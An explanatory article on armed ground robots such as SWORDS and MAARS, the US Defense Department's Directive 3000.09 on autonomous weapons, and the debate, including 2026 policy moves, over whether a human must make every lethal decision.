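# Armed Ground Robots and the Requirement That a Human Make Every Lethal Decision

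## Armed ground robots and the people who control them

An armed ground robot is an uncrewed land vehicle that carries a weapon, most often a machine gun. It is one kind of unmanned ground vehicle, a class that also includes bomb-disposal robots and load carriers. A person may drive such a vehicle by remote control, software may drive it, or the two may share the driving. In *Armaments and Munitions for Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a 2013 industry briefing, Dean traced armed ground robots to the Second World War, when the German army used small explosive-laden vehicles such as the Goliath and the Soviet Union turned several types of tank into remote-controlled "teletanks".

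Nearly all the ground robots the United States used in Iraq and Afghanistan were unarmed. *Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), a paper written for the Naval War College by Army lieutenant colonel Lisa Shay, put the total at 6,000 or more, most of them for scouting or bomb disposal. The paper used "lethally-armed" only for robots carrying something designed to kill, such as a rifle or a grenade launcher, which excludes a bomb-disposal arm that might injure somebody. In 2013, while the Army and Marine Corps were trying out armed prototypes, their officers held that a person must decide every use of lethal force, and the prototypes already worked that way.

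### From camera image to shot

They ran by teleoperation, direct remote control in which the machine moves and fires only on an operator's commands. Shay divided any robot into sensors, a processor, and actuators that move the vehicle or work a tool. In a teleoperated robot a person receives the sensor data over a communications link and controls the actuators. In an autonomous robot the processor controls them without human intervention. She used "semi-autonomous" for a robot that a person mostly controls but whose software handles some behaviour, and her example was a remotely driven robot whose motor cuts out four inches from a wall. (Pentagon weapons policy uses the same word in another sense, which turns on who selects the target.)

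A teleoperated robot's camera films the scene and sends video by radio or cable to the operator's control unit. The operator watches the screen and turns the gun with a joystick. When the reticle, the aiming mark on the screen, is over something the operator has identified as a target, the operator decides whether to fire. To fire, the operator pulls a trigger or presses a button, and the control unit sends a coded command. The robot responds only to properly coded commands. The operator then sees the result on the video.

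Each step adds delay. In *Remote lethality* (Lopez, 2014), Robert Testa, the technical lead for remote weapons at the Army's Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey, said his branch wanted video to reach the screen within 250 milliseconds, about the point where people start to notice a lag. The branch also followed the principle that a weapon should stop what it is doing when the link to its operator breaks.

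Soldiers had used most of this equipment for years before anyone put it on a robot. A remote weapon station such as the Army's CROWS lets a gunner sit under armour inside a vehicle and work the gun on the roof with a screen and a joystick. By 2014 the Army had fitted CROWS to more than 20 kinds of vehicle, from the Humvee to the Abrams tank. An armed robot moves the gunner out of the vehicle, to control the gun over a longer link. *Army and Marines* (2013), a news report from an industry conference, includes the views of Colonel Stuart Hatfield, who ran the Army staff branch for unmanned ground systems. He saw the difference as one of degree. Soldiers were comfortable with the weapon station, he said, and the open question was how far to extend remote operation, whether to a guard tower or to a moving vehicle.

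The longer link has a drawback for the operator. Shay pointed out that, with the technology of the time, each robot needed its own operator, so a force with robots needed at least as many soldiers as one without. Lieutenant Colonel Matt England wrote robot requirements at Fort Benning, the Army's infantry and armour school in Georgia. In *Combat Robot Ready for Limelight*, an article from AFCEA, the military electronics association that publishes *SIGNAL* magazine, he feared that armed robots might endanger more lives than they saved, because troops would have to protect them. In a squad of nine, the soldier driving the robot cannot use his or her own weapon, and the others may have to give the robot covering fire.

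Military writers describe the person's role in terms of a loop, the cycle of finding a target, deciding to attack it and firing. A person is *in the loop* when the robot fires only when that person orders it to. For example, the maker of MAARS, the robot at the centre of the 2013 debate, promises a "Warfighter-in-the-loop, commanding all actions at all times" in sales text reprinted by the equipment directory Army Guide.

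A person is *on the loop* when the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can stop it. The Aegis air-defence system on warships and the land-based Patriot missile system can both run in this mode. Pentagon spokesperson Maureen Schumann told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that both were human-supervised systems the United States had operated for decades. She added that the Defense Department had no unmanned autonomous weapon that used lethal force.

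With a person *out of the loop*, the machine acts by itself and nobody can stop it in time. A land mine is the clearest example, because it explodes under whoever steps on it, long after the soldier who laid it has gone. Lieutenant Colonel Michael Hixson of the Marine Corps compared mines with armed robots in *Army and Marines*, saying of mines that "we can't control them".

### MAARS

The Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System is a tracked, battery-powered robot. Foster-Miller, a Massachusetts company that became part of QinetiQ North America, designed it for combat from the start and shipped the first one to the military in June 2008. QinetiQ's brochure *MAARS Modular Advanced Armed Robotic System* (2021) lists a weight of up to 370 pounds (167 kg) with all sensors, weapons and ammunition aboard, and a top speed of 7 miles per hour (about 11 km/h, misprinted in the brochure as 1.5). The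 batteries last 8 to 12 hours in use, or up to a week in sleep mode.

The operator monitors the robot's surroundings through day and night cameras, motion detectors, a microphone and a system that locates the source of hostile gunfire. The main weapon is an M240B, the 7.62 mm medium machine gun that American infantry also carry, with 450 rounds. The U.S. Marine Corps training text *M240B Medium Machine Gun* lists a full rate of 650 rounds a minute, which would use up the robot's supply in about 40 seconds of continuous fire. Four tubes launch 40 mm grenades, and soldiers load each tube separately, so one robot can carry both lethal and less-lethal rounds.

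The operator can also use less-lethal options, such as talking through a loudspeaker, sounding a siren, dazzling people with an eye-safe laser, or firing sponge, smoke or tear-gas grenades. QinetiQ lists 40 mm buckshot as less-lethal too, though it is more dangerous than that term suggests. The turret rotates 360 degrees, and the gun can point at the ground near civilians or rise to 60 degrees to reach upper floors.

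QinetiQ's published distances are less clear. The brochure gives an operating range of "over 3,280 ft/1 km from operator", and the older text in Army Guide has "well over 1 kilometer". QinetiQ's product page, *MAARS weaponized robot*, gives no control range but says soldiers can place the robot's sensors "up to several kilometers away", a figure that also appears in the brochure. Other descriptions of MAARS put the control distance at about 800 to 1,000 metres. Perhaps the larger figure measures how far the robot can be from the base it protects, with its operator between them, but QinetiQ does not explain it. About a kilometre over open ground is the safer figure to use, and walls reduce that range sharply.

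By 2012 the machine had begun to take over a little of the operator's work. Marines at Quantico, Virginia, had a MAARS that obeyed about 40 spoken commands, including ones to turn, stop and aim the turret in a given direction, according to Stars and Stripes' *Smart gun on wheels, robotic mule latest steps in automated warriors* (2012). Three years earlier, voice control had covered only driving. It was meant to let the operator look up from the screen. Software also corrected the aim for wind and range. The operator still controlled firing, and in the earlier version had to enter the firing command by hand. Jason Montano, QinetiQ's product manager for MAARS, told Hambling (2013), in *Are Robot Warriors Finally Coming to the Battlefield?*, that nobody could fire the weapons without operator control, and that an operator out of danger did not have to decide in an instant.

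### SWORDS in Iraq

Much of the design of MAARS responds to problems with an earlier robot, SWORDS (Special Weapons Observation Reconnaissance Detection System), which was Foster-Miller's Talon bomb-disposal robot with a light machine gun on top. In January 2005, The Washington Times (2005) reported that the Army planned to send 18 of them to fight in Iraq that spring, and that each would fire only when its operator pressed a button after identifying a target on video. The deployment came more than two years late. Bob Quinn, the Foster-Miller and later QinetiQ executive in charge of the Talon line, told Seffers, in *Robots Arming for Combat Duty*, that Army special operations units experimented with SWORDS in 2005 but sent the robots back because the Army had issued no safety release.

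Three SWORDS reached Iraq in the summer of 2007 with the 3rd Infantry Division. By then a SWORDS had moved without a command, though accounts differ on which part moved. In *Armed robots sidelined in Iraqi fight* (2008), Magnuson reported that Kevin Fahey, the Army's executive officer for ground combat systems, said it was the turret. Fahey said the gun had never fired by itself but that "everybody lost confidence in it". Years later, in *Unpacking the idea of armed ground robots*, Magnuson wrote that the chassis had moved during a demonstration for senior officers shortly before the deployment. There may have been two incidents. Hambling traced the uncommanded movements to a loose wire in one case and a faulty solder joint in another, and reported that neither fault was on a robot that went to Iraq and that the maker had since doubled the wiring and the soldering.

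The Army reacted strongly to these small faults. The commander in Iraq ordered his troops to use the robots as fixed gun positions, so soldiers weighed down the chassis with sandbags and the robots never patrolled a street. Quinn complained at the time that if a mobile weapon could not move, "then why not just put it on a tripod". England had opposed the deployment because of concerns about mechanical safety and training. "Nobody had the remotest idea of how to employ a ground robot," he said in AFCEA's *Armed Ground Robots Prepare for Action*. Fahey warned that one serious accident might keep armed robots out of the Army for 10 or 20 years.

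The Army had also approved 80 more SWORDS. A spokesman attributed the delay to limited funds, according to *Rifle Robots Rigged and Ready* (2007), and the robots were never built.

When the press reported in April 2008 that the Army had pulled the robots out, the manufacturer, QinetiQ, called the report "an urban legend" and said that SWORDS was still in the field, according to Gizmodo. Quinn later told Seffers that the three robots had passed to the next unit in rotation and that "they saved lives". The company has since said that the deployment lasted six years and that the robots protected a site, which it counts as a combat role.

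The company seems to be right that the robots were not withdrawn, since an Army project official also confirmed in 2008 that they were still in Iraq, doing surveillance and guard duty. The claim of six years is harder to believe. Six years from mid-2007 would run past the departure of American forces from Iraq at the end of 2011, and Seffers, writing before the 2013 trials, listed no armed ground robot as deployed anywhere. As for lives saved, the same Army official said that SWORDS had not yet used its gun in combat. A guard robot can save a life by letting a soldier watch a road from behind cover, but Quinn gave no details, and his earlier remark about the tripod suggests that he had a low opinion of the arrangement at the time.

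The resulting robot, MAARS, had a lower centre of gravity and a turret that could turn all the way round, whereas the gun on SWORDS could swing only 20 degrees from the front. An icon on the operator's screen shows which way the gun is pointing, and a map marks the positions of friendly troops. A lockout stops the gun from firing towards the operator unless somebody overrides it. Even so, when Quinn spoke to Seffers, the Army's test centre had cleared soldiers to use MAARS only "up to the point of firing live rounds".

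### The 2013 trials at Fort Benning

The Army next held a public demonstration of armed robots from 7 to 10 October 2013, at Fort Benning's Red Cloud Range. It had expected seven vehicles that could carry weapons, and it wanted robots able to engage targets out to 800 metres, according to a press release quoted in iHLS's *UGVs to demonstrate power, speed*. Four took part in the shooting: iRobot's Warrior, HDT Robotics' Protector, Northrop Grumman's CaMEL and MAARS, which Dean's company brought. Dean blamed that month's government furloughs for the absences.

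In the tests described in AFCEA's *Army Tests Ground Robots*, every robot carried a single M240B to keep the comparison simple. Soldiers fired the guns by wireless controller at pop-up targets 150 to 200 metres away, using 50 to 100 rounds per target. Evaluators scored general accuracy and how hard each weapon was to sight, load and unload. During practice, the crew kept the HDT robot on a chain for safety while it fired, according to CIO's *US Army evaluates self-driving, machine gun-toting robots* (2013).

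Officers liked the robots they saw. In *Unmanned ground vehicles demonstrated* (Duke, 2013), Lieutenant Colonel Willie Smith, who headed the unmanned ground systems branch at Fort Benning, said that robots would one day count as part of the team. Don Sando, the civilian in charge of requirements there, was more guarded. He called safety a prime concern, by which he meant that the robots should apply force "when and where we want them to".

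The trials showed that a soldier with a radio controller could hit targets with a robot's machine gun on a prepared range, but the targets stood at no more than a quarter of the desired distance, no civilians walked behind them, and nobody was jamming the radio. The Army stressed that the event was not part of any purchasing programme. Dean's briefing summarised what customers wanted that autumn: "Automatic engagement is not desired currently."

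No order for MAARS followed. The original contract was for six, with plans for another 46 MAARS and SWORDS robots, but Hambling could not establish how many the company delivered. The Marine Corps displayed MAARS at an exposition in January 2015. Marines found it too small to ram through a door but too big to move smoothly along a tight corridor. Almost a decade after the Iraq deployment, Magnuson found no armed ground robot in the American inventory and no funded programme to buy one. QinetiQ was still advertising MAARS in 2021. HDT has since supplied a larger armed robot, the Hunter WOLF, for soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division to try, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Armaments Center Partners with Industry to Explore Concepts for Integrating Lethal Payloads*.

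### Where a missed shot goes

Uncommanded movement was one reason for the Army's caution. Hatfield gave another in 2013, which applies even when a robot does exactly what its operator orders. A ground robot shoots across the ground, so a round that misses keeps going until it hits something else, possibly a civilian the operator never saw, whereas a round fired down from an aircraft hits the ground near its target.

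The M240B's standard ball round can travel up to 3,725 metres, according to the U.S. Army field manual *The Infantry Rifle Platoon and Squad* (2007), and the U.S. Marine Corps text puts the gun's effective range for suppressing an enemy at 1,800 metres. A Marine project officer said in 2012 that the targeting camera on MAARS could see "well past 1,000 meters", which is still perhaps a third of the distance a stray round can travel. Better optics would narrow the gap, such as those on Northrop Grumman's CaMEL, which could identify targets at up to 3.5 kilometres. But even at close range, a camera aimed at a man in a doorway does not show the operator who is behind the wall.

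A bullet travels the full 3,725 metres only if the barrel is raised. If the gun is level and one metre above flat ground, a bullet fired at the M240B's muzzle velocity of 2,750 feet per second hits the ground in a little under half a second, after less than 400 metres. Tilting the barrel up very slightly can keep the fire low enough to hit a standing person for about 600 metres, which infantry call grazing fire. So a burst that misses a man at 150 metres, the distance used at Fort Benning, can still hit somebody several hundred metres behind him. A miss at an upper window is worse, because the gun is already pointing upwards and the bullet may come down far beyond anything on the operator's screen.

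A soldier firing the same gun would send bullets just as far, so the danger applies to ground fire in general. But a robot changes how much the person firing knows about the place. A gunner on the spot can look around and listen, and has often walked the ground, whereas an operator a kilometre away has the camera picture, the microphone and a map. Testa described the weapon he had to work with as "dumb bullets at 10 per second", in contrast to the single guided missile that a drone launches. The safeguards on MAARS do little for civilians beyond the target, because the lockout protects the operator and the map does not mark them as it does friendly troops who carry tracking equipment.

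## What United States policy says about who decides to kill

In August 2013 military officers and outside experts discussed armed robots at the annual conference of the Association for Unmanned Vehicle Systems International, a trade body. Bill Powers of the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, a think tank, said that when it came to killing people, "there needs to be a man in the loop to make that decision". He said "they" believed the same, apparently meaning the Army and the Marine Corps. His biggest fear, according to *Army and Marines*, was that somebody would arm a self-driving vehicle and program it for a task, and that it would start shooting. Lieutenant Colonel Hixson said that Marine officials agreed and that any lethal system needed a man in the loop controlling it. Both services still wanted autonomy for vehicles that would follow troops with ammunition, water and batteries.

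A think-tank speaker said the quoted words, a Marine officer agreed with them, and the news report credited the view to "most" Army and Marine officials. That is decent evidence of what people working on military robots believed, but none of these speakers could bind the Defense Department. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter had issued the department's policy on autonomous weapons nine months earlier. If the whole department had agreed that an individual would decide every use of lethal force, that policy ought to include the rule, but it does not.

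### How Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon

Carter's policy is Directive 3000.09, an internal order that binds the armed services and the rest of the department. In January 2023 his successor, Kathleen Hicks, issued a new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An official called the reissue "a clarification, not a major change" in a report carried by DoD ManTech, the department's manufacturing technology programme.

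Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once somebody has switched it on, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Selecting a target means identifying a particular target or group of targets for attack. The 2012 definition used "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. Dropping "human" did not change the meaning, because the 2023 glossary defines an operator as a person.

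A semi-autonomous weapon system is one whose users intend it to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a certain model. The software can find and track possible targets and point them out to the operator. Once the operator has selected targets, the software can rank them and choose when to fire.

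Under this definition, a weapon that could pick its own targets still counts as semi-autonomous if the military intends to use it only against targets an operator has picked. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, pointed out that the military already fields some weapons that count as semi-autonomous only because of policy.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches the directive's categories to the loop terms. It uses "out of the loop" for autonomous weapons in general, although the directive's definition of autonomous weapons also covers those that a person supervises and can stop.

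| Category in the directive | The operator's part | Loop term | Senior review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semi-autonomous | Selects each target or specific group | In the loop | No |
| Autonomous, operator-supervised | Watches and can stop an attack | On the loop | Yes, except for some defences against equipment such as missiles |
| Autonomous, unsupervised | Activates the weapon | Out of the loop | Yes, unless it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

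### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central sentence requires both kinds of weapon to be designed so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Commanders may be far from the weapon and may make their decisions hours before it fires. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. A 2018 United States government paper quoted by the service called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions of the same weapon.

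Suppose a commander posts a robot at a bridge for one night, with software that recognises enemy armoured vehicles and shoots at them. The commander has studied the ground, confirmed that civilians have left, read the test results, and set the hours and the area, but nobody looks at each vehicle before the robot fires. A human-in-the-loop requirement would forbid this. Under the directive, senior officials could approve the robot if they thought the commander's earlier decisions amounted to enough judgment. Their review criteria permit this reading because they require the design to allow human judgment in the "planning and employment processes for the weapon", and planning happens before anybody knows which vehicles will come down the road.

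Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that neither version of the directive makes clear what level of judgment is appropriate or who will determine it. The first objection is fair, since the directive gives officials no standard to apply. The second is weaker, because the directive does name the officials who must approve the most autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch also noted that the 2023 text replaced "shall", the usual word for a legal obligation, with "will". A Pentagon official told campaigners that the change followed the department's style guide and was not meant to alter anything.

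Allied governments use similarly loose wording. British policy since November 2024 has called for "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site. In its wider doctrine, Britain promises "meaningful human control", the phrase many campaigners favour. It plans to achieve this through "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American standard. NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

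The little evidence available on Russia concerns practice. *Defining Autonomy*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes Russia's V2U drone as fully autonomous and its makers as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that bind the West. This is an American opinion about a weapon, and it is weak evidence of what rules Russian commanders must follow. The analysts are also inconsistent, writing that nobody has yet fielded a drone with true autonomy from start to finish and later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

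### Testing and senior review

The directive requires developers to test hardware and software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get more input from the operator. This is the closest the directive comes to returning a decision to a person during an attack, and it applies only when the weapon would otherwise exceed its limits. Testers must examine the weapon again if a change, such as one caused by machine learning, gives it a new operating state.

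The operator's controls must also show clearly which actions the operator performs, which the system performs, and how to switch functions on and off. A supervisor with only seconds to intervene needs to know what the machine is about to do.

Testing is meant to limit errors rather than eliminate them. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as an attack on people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Under the directive, developers should reduce the probability and consequences of such attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". According to the glossary, this does not mean achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking anything.

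Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. The weapon needs another review before operational use, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. The reviewers check the provision for human judgment, the limits on time and area, the safeguards against failure and tampering, the testing, and the legal review. In the first review, they also check that the design accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. A working group of lawyers, testers and staff officers advises them. If the developers later change the algorithms or the intended targets enough to take the weapon outside the original approval, it needs a new review.

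None of the exemptions covers an autonomous weapon that shoots at people. They cover semi-autonomous weapons, non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment, and certain supervised weapons that defend against attack by equipment, including sudden attacks that leave little time to react. However, the deputy secretary can waive the whole senior review "in cases of urgent military need". A law passed for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when that happens.

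The Congressional Research Service states that United States policy does not prohibit the development or use of autonomous weapons, "[c]ontrary to a number of news reports". The policy includes a procedure for approving them, and none of the approval criteria requires a person to authorise each attack.

The public has little evidence of how strictly the reviewers work. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that the department had not yet required any weapon to go through the senior review. Breaking Defense (2023) took this to mean either that nobody had proposed a weapon autonomous and lethal enough to need the review, or that the department had waived it. In 2023 a spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Three years later DefenseScoop (2026) still found the department "largely unforthcoming". Congress is better placed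 to know, because the law requires the Pentagon to report to the congressional defence committees every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

### Where MAARS fits

MAARS is what the directive calls a remotely operated platform, meaning that someone who is not aboard actively controls it. The directive's statement of purpose expressly includes armed platforms of this kind. The 2012 text covered "manned and unmanned platforms". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank that annotated the changes, explained that the new wording clarifies that unarmed vehicles fall outside the policy.

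MAARS is not an autonomous weapon, because its operator picks every target. It is at most semi-autonomous, a category that may include aids such as its gunfire locator and aim-correcting software. One could argue that it has too little autonomy even for that category, since a person controls every burst. Either way, it needs no senior review. The "Warfighter-in-the-loop" promised by its maker, QinetiQ, reflects the company's design and what its customers wanted, not a requirement of Directive 3000.09.

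If engineers gave MAARS software that could recognise an armed man and shoot him after a soldier had switched it on, the robot would become an autonomous weapon, even if an operator was watching and could stop it. Because it would shoot at people, no exemption would apply. The senior officials would have to review it, but they could approve it.

Under the current definitions, an early prototype could also fire on a range, as the robots did at Fort Benning, before anyone had conducted either senior review. For a smaller programme, formal development starts only after the preliminary design review, and the directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments. The testing and safety rules would still apply to the prototype.

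### What officials say the directive requires

Some officials have described the directive as much stricter than it is. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements in the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said that existing policy required "a human within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quoted him and said he was "simply wrong". The text of the directive supports that judgment. The mistake could still have practical effects, because an officer who believes policy requires a human decision will probably ask industry for weapons that include one.

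In June 2026, a Defense Department official repeated the claim in a stronger form, telling the Washington news outlet NOTUS that, according to Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous functions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* included the statement alongside lawmakers' worries about AI in the war in Iran. The directive does not use the phrase "in the loop" or state that requirement in other words.

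Perhaps the official meant only that a person is always involved somewhere, since somebody activates the weapon and a commander answers for it. That is nearly true, but it is equally true of the robot at the bridge, which chooses which vehicles to attack. If "in the loop" has its usual meaning, the statement is also wrong about past practice, because Patriot and Aegis have long been able to run with the operator only supervising. The official also said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions", without explaining which decisions are critical. The official's claim that responsibility for the lawful use of AI rests with the operator and the chain of command is better supported, because the directive holds the people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to the law of war.

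Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the Middle East, made a plainer promise in March 2026, writing on X that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot". *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study of AI in military decision-making, opens its summary with his words. The statement may well be accurate about how his own forces fight, but it does not bind other commanders or his successor.

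### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews of the directive after that. Its stated purposes are to keep up with fast-changing AI and to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of systems that respect the chain of command. It also directs the department to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Another provision seeks to prevent companies from switching off AI the military depends on, a few months after the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic (Congressional Research Service, *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026).

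The memorandum contains no instruction to keep or drop the standard of appropriate human judgment. It does require AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A system with a person on the loop could meet that definition even if the person did not approve any shots in advance.

The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version or announced a delay, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version, though an unpublished one may exist. A fiscal year 2024 law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and explain the reasons, but the public might not hear of such a notice. Until a new text is published, the public cannot reliably judge whether any revision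 has loosened or tightened the human role.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Arizona Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether the 90-day deadline allowed enough analysis of the risks to American troops, and asked first how the new version would prevent friendly fire. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, was less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but thought Congress could make a difference by writing the central role of the human into law.

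A new text would also depend on people to carry it out. The 2023 directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the department's Responsible AI plan, a list of 64 efforts. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of them incomplete as of April 2026, so officials reviewing an AI weapon have to check it against an unfinished plan. The division in charge had filled three of its ten positions, and its working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

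### The revised targeting doctrine

The Pentagon had already changed another document that bears on who decides, its joint targeting doctrine, which commanders use to choose and attack targets. It approved the new version in April 2026 without announcing it, and the change became public that June when Bloomberg reported on internal documents. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a Beninese news report based on Bloomberg's, described the revision as opening the way to more use of AI in designating targets.

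The doctrine reportedly describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", apparently as an evolution from today's human-in-the-loop systems. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026), an article on a software company's blog, concluded that this wording ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger.

That conclusion goes further than the quoted words. The "actions" could include moving a camera or proposing a target, and a description of where technology is going does not necessarily permit its use. Wondrasek also quoted the doctrine's warning against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Only the 2018 edition is public, so outsiders cannot check the context of either phrase. Even on a cautious reading, though, the doctrine treats monitoring as the next stage after human-in-the-loop systems, which is hard to reconcile with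 the official's assurance to NOTUS that a human is always in the loop.

Directive 3000.09 also has a gap in how it treats targeting software. It covers weapon systems, and a program that only recommends targets to a headquarters is not obviously a weapon, even if a tired officer approves everything it proposes. The CSIS analysts want the definition of an autonomous weapon to include software that selects targets and commands the weapons that strike them.

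### Congress and the new command

The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027 addresses the same gap. It would direct the Pentagon to revise the directive to cover AI that supports or recommends decisions about force, including planning operations and developing targets. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change" in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. He said planners had used a lot of such software in the war in Iran.

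The Senate Armed Services Committee went into more detail in the draft it finished on 10 June. The draft would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" and "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force" into law. Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that weapons would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or end an attack, and have a fail-safe that permits manual control. They would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would make the senior review a legal requirement, set up a register of failures and near misses, and prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

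In the nuclear clause, the committee was willing to take a decision away from machines altogether. But for other weapons it specified what a person must be able to see and stop, and it urged the department to "maximize uses" of the new technology. NOTUS noted that the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like. The Senate text would thus give legal force to something close to human-on-the-loop control, with better records than the directive requires, but it would not enact the rule that Powers and Hixson wanted.

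The bill would also rely heavily on the Pentagon's operational testing office to establish that the weapons work as expected, but the administration's budget request would cut that office by two-thirds. In July, Liang considered it uncertain whether the Senate provisions would get through the full Congress, and lawmakers were still working on the defence bill in early December.

The Senate draft also proposed a new military command for robotics. On 30 September Hegseth announced his own plan for one, the Autonomous Warfare Command, under a four-star officer who would bring together the services' scattered drone programmes. An internal memo of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for sending the president a candidate to lead it and 1 October 2027 for the command to reach its first working capability. Creating a combatant command requires legislation, but according to the memo, the defense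 secretary could "delegate available authorities as necessary" if none came (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The published details of the memo concern staffing, careers, buying authority and speed of production, and none of them determines who would decide to fire. Directive 3000.09 already applies to every combatant command, so the new commander would have to follow whatever version is then in force, including the requirement to use each weapon only in the way its reviewers approved.

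## What counts as a lethal decision and which parts a machine can take over

Powers and Hixson wanted a person to decide every use of lethal force, but neither is on record explaining what deciding involves. A soldier who watches a man on a screen for a minute and then shoots him has plainly made a decision. It is less clear that a soldier decides anything if he presses a button whenever software draws a red box around somebody. A commander might also order a robot to shoot any armed man who crosses a field before dawn, and be asleep when it fires. If all of these count as decisions by an individual, the requirement rules out very little.

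### The steps of an engagement

In military language, an engagement is an attack on a particular target. It has several steps that overlap in practice, and software can do much of the work without making the lethal decision.

| Step | What happens | What software can do while a person still decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | The robot sweeps an area with its sensors | All of it |
| Detect | Something stands out as a possible target | All of it, though the operator may never see what the software misses |
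| Identify | Operator or software works out who or what it is | Suggest an answer that the operator can check |
| Track | The sensors follow the same person or object | All of it, if the software reports when it loses the target |
| Aim | The gun turns and corrects for range and wind | All of it |
| Choose | Somebody settles on this target and on attacking it | Rank and recommend |
| Fire | The weapon shoots | Carry out the order and time the shot |
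| Stop | The attack ends, or never starts | Stop on its own, but never override a person's order to stop |

The Department of Defense permits nearly all of this in a semi-autonomous weapon, and also lets software steer a missile on its final approach.

Identification is the step where a person can most easily lose the decision to software without noticing. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), an essay by a man who led an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes a figure in an upstairs window who could be hanging laundry or getting ready to shoot. Once someone decides which it is, the choice to fire often follows. An operator who can see the window can reject a software label such as "armed man". But if the operator sees only a red icon on a map, the software has in effect chosen the target, even if a person fires the weapon.

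Software can block a shot without human approval, because the requirement covers only the use of lethal force. The lockout on MAARS does this when the gun points towards the operator. Ramos would welcome software that compares his sensor feeds and points out contradictions, which he thinks might have prevented a mistake he made in 2009, but he wants a person to make the lethal decision.

### How much one decision can cover

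A machine gun such as the one on MAARS fires too fast for anyone to decide on each bullet, so the smallest decision an operator can make is whether to fire a burst.

A decision can also cover shooting one person, for as many bursts as it takes. That seems reasonable for a few seconds, but if he drops his rifle and raises his hands after the first burst, the permission has to end because the reason for shooting him has gone.

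If an operator sees five men setting up a mortar behind a wall and selects all five, one lethal decision can fairly cover the group, because the operator has looked at each man and the reason for attacking applies to every one. That decision does not cover a sixth person who runs in with a stretcher.

A whole attack is a harder case. When a commander orders soldiers to take a farmhouse from an enemy squad, the soldiers at the door still have to decide who is armed, who has given up and who simply lives there. Armies can accept such broad orders partly because other people make these smaller decisions. If robots carry out the same order by themselves, no person makes them.

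The broadest case is pre-authorisation, in which a person gives a machine permission in advance to fire within set limits of target type, place and time, such as at any armed person inside a particular fence for the next hour. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the International Committee of the Red Cross, sorts the possible limits into controls on the weapon (such as the types of target it may attack), on the environment where it operates, and on how people and the machine interact. Someone who pre-authorises fire relies mainly on controls on the weapon and its environment.

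In pre-authorisation, unlike the smaller decisions, a person describes the targets instead of pointing to them. An operator might select five particular men behind a wall, whereas a commander who permits fire at armed people inside a fence has picked nobody and may not know whether anyone will come. Software then works out who fits the description. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher at the Stockholm institute, told the New Zealand defence magazine Line of Defence (2021) that his main concern about autonomous weapons was that "the user does not know or choose the specific target".

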